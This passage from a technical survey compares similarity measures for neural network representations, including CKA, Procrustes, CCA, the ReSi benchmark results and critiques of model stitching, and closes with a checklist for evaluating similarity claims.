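Ding and colleagues proposed judging similarity measures by sensitivity and specificity, as medical tests are judged. A measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). Projection-weighted CCA failed a simple check of specificity. It measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA passed this check but failed the deletion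 test above.

To measure both properties, they assembled sets of representations that differed in a known way and chose the most accurate one as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, then correlated the two rankings. The table gives the results for language models.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
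|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Each measure did well when the representations came from different layers and poorly when only the seeds differed, with a partial exception in the third row. The 100 models in that row performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the measures captured some of this variation using only activations on ordinary sentences. In the last two rows accuracy varied less, which may be why the correlations are so low. For image networks,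 the correlations between distance and accuracy on corrupted pictures were also low, at 0.06 or less. A similarity score therefore can't replace testing on unusual inputs when models differ only in their seeds.

The *ReSi* benchmark widened the comparison to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in outputs between networks that vary only in their seed. For the other four, the researchers decided in advance which representations should be more similar, in the first three cases by varying the training:

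- Some networks learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or wholly random.
- Some see training data with an artificial clue that gives away the label, and for others the clue is unreliable.
- Some train on altered copies of the data, which should make them less sensitive to such changes.
- Within a single network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

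In the first three tests, a good measure should give higher scores to pairs of networks trained in the same way than to pairs trained differently. A result of 1 means the measure separated the two kinds of pair perfectly. The fourth test uses a rank correlation. The table shows results for three measures on BERT and on ResNet18, an image network. "Overlap" is a form of neighbourhood overlap.

| Test | CKA, BERT | Procrustes, BERT | Overlap, BERT | CKA, ResNet18 | Procrustes, ResNet18 | Overlap, ResNet18 |
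|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered copies | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

No measure did best for every type of network. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Neighbourhood overlap did best on images. GULP, which defines distance through predictions, had a correlation of −0.30 with differences in BERT's outputs, so defining a measure through predictions does not ensure that it tracks a network's actual predictions.

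The first three designed tests assume that different training produced different representations. The benchmark's creators checked this assumption through the networks' performance but could not guarantee it. They compared only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test. The rankings are a reasonable guide for choosing a measure for networks like these, but weaker evidence about middle layers or much larger models.

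### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. A small trainable layer, called a stitch, connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Both networks stay frozen while the stitch trains. If the combination is about as accurate as the receiver on its own, the two networks count as compatible where they are joined. Earlier studies found that networks trained on the same task in different ways usually pass this test.

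Klabunde and colleagues explain that training a stitch takes more computation than calculating a score, and that randomness in the training makes the result less stable. A more serious objection is that high accuracy may come largely from the stitch itself rather than from similarity between the representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of small residual networks to much earlier layers of other networks and still reached high accuracy. They suspect that the stitch finds a different representation that happens to give the right answers, rather than reproducing the one the receiving network normally receives at that layer.

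*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports this suspicion. Stitches trained for accuracy could produce activations very unlike those the receiver normally processes, and the resulting scores failed to identify corresponding layers, a test that CKA passes easily. The paper also examines training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations, for example by least squares, which makes stitching partly a test of representational similarity again.

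Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two networks have little in common. They trained a receiver to recognize greyscale handwritten digits, with 99.0% accuracy, and a sender to recognize plain patches of colour. They then trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone, with each colour standing for one digit. The combined network was 100% accurate at every point where they joined the two.

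Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make 6,000 examples of each. Although these clusters came from no network, they also stitched successfully into a digit classifier. This is unsurprising because a linear map plus a shift can send ten random points in a space of many dimensions to any ten chosen targets, so it can move each cluster to where the receiver assigns the desired digit. Successful stitching shows that the sender separates the classes, which a linear probe could have shown more simply.

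Failure to stitch two networks together is also inconclusive, because training may not have found a suitable stitch. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching can't establish whether two networks capture the same information. In the usual setting, using digits whose background colour matched the label, they found that a sender that had learned only colour was fully compatible with a receiver that had learned only shape. Their strongest examples depart from normal practice, because they train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned.

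*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to testing in only one direction. Standard stitching checks whether the receiver's late layers can use the sender's output, but not which inputs each network treats as the same. The colour network treats a red 0 and a red 7 as the same, while the digit network distinguishes them. Comparing these invariances would reveal the difference between the networks, even though the stitched network classifies perfectly.

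### How much the counterexamples matter

Davari and colleagues say that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. This is reasonable for deliberate manipulation, because people don't ordinarily train networks to produce a chosen CKA map, and CKA almost always matched the correct layers of normally trained networks in the 2019 layer-matching test. It is less convincing for outliers, which arise without manipulation, as the dominant images and massive activations in the previous section show.

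They also recommend using several measures, which helps when the measures fail in different ways. If one of 10,000 activation vectors moves far away, CKA can fall sharply, but only about 11 of the 10,000 lists of ten nearest neighbours change, so neighbourhood overlap stays almost the same. Projection-weighted CCA responds to deleted components that CKA misses. Adding representational similarity analysis (RSA) to CKA helps much less. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the same weights enter the RSA and CKA scores when two networks have the same distinct neurons and differ only in how strongly they scale them or how often they copy them. The two scores will therefore usually agree, even when both are misleading. Using several measures cannot make up for leaving out the output layer.

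Similarity can still help explain behaviour when there is a reason to expect a link. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) studied models that connect a vision network to a language model through a small adapter. They compared the cosine similarities between images with those between the matching captions. The typical gap between two vision models was 1.3 times the gap between two text models, while the gap between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times as large as that between two text models.

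An adapter has to translate between these two arrangements, so a mismatch should cause errors. The researchers tested this by leaving a concept out of the paired images and text used for fine-tuning. The combined model then failed to recognize that concept, even though both of its parts had already learned it. Combinations of better-aligned networks also made fewer errors of several known kinds. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because better-aligned networks may be better in other ways, but the fine-tuning experiment makes a causal link more plausible. Gideoni and colleagues describe similar behaviour as a likely but not guaranteed consequence of equivalent representations.

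### A checklist for published claims

A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that two models "represent the same thing":

1. Which inputs did the researchers use, and how many? A score from ordinary web text doesn't support a claim about following instructions, and a wide layer needs many more inputs than a narrow one.
2. What exactly did they compute? The kernel, its bandwidth, the centering and any rescaling can each change the answer.
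3. What would unrelated networks score? Shuffled inputs show the level expected by chance, untrained networks show how much comes from the inputs and the architecture, and two copies trained from different seeds show how high a realistic score can be.
4. Does the result survive without the inputs that have the longest activation vectors?
5. Does a second measure with a different weakness agree? For CKA, neighbourhood overlap or a version of CCA is more informative than another comparison of distance tables.
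6. Do the models give the same answers to the same inputs, including inputs unlike their training data? Equal accuracy is not enough.
7. Did anyone intervene? If two models use the same information, removing it from each should cause the same errors in both. A successful stitch is not a substitute for this test.
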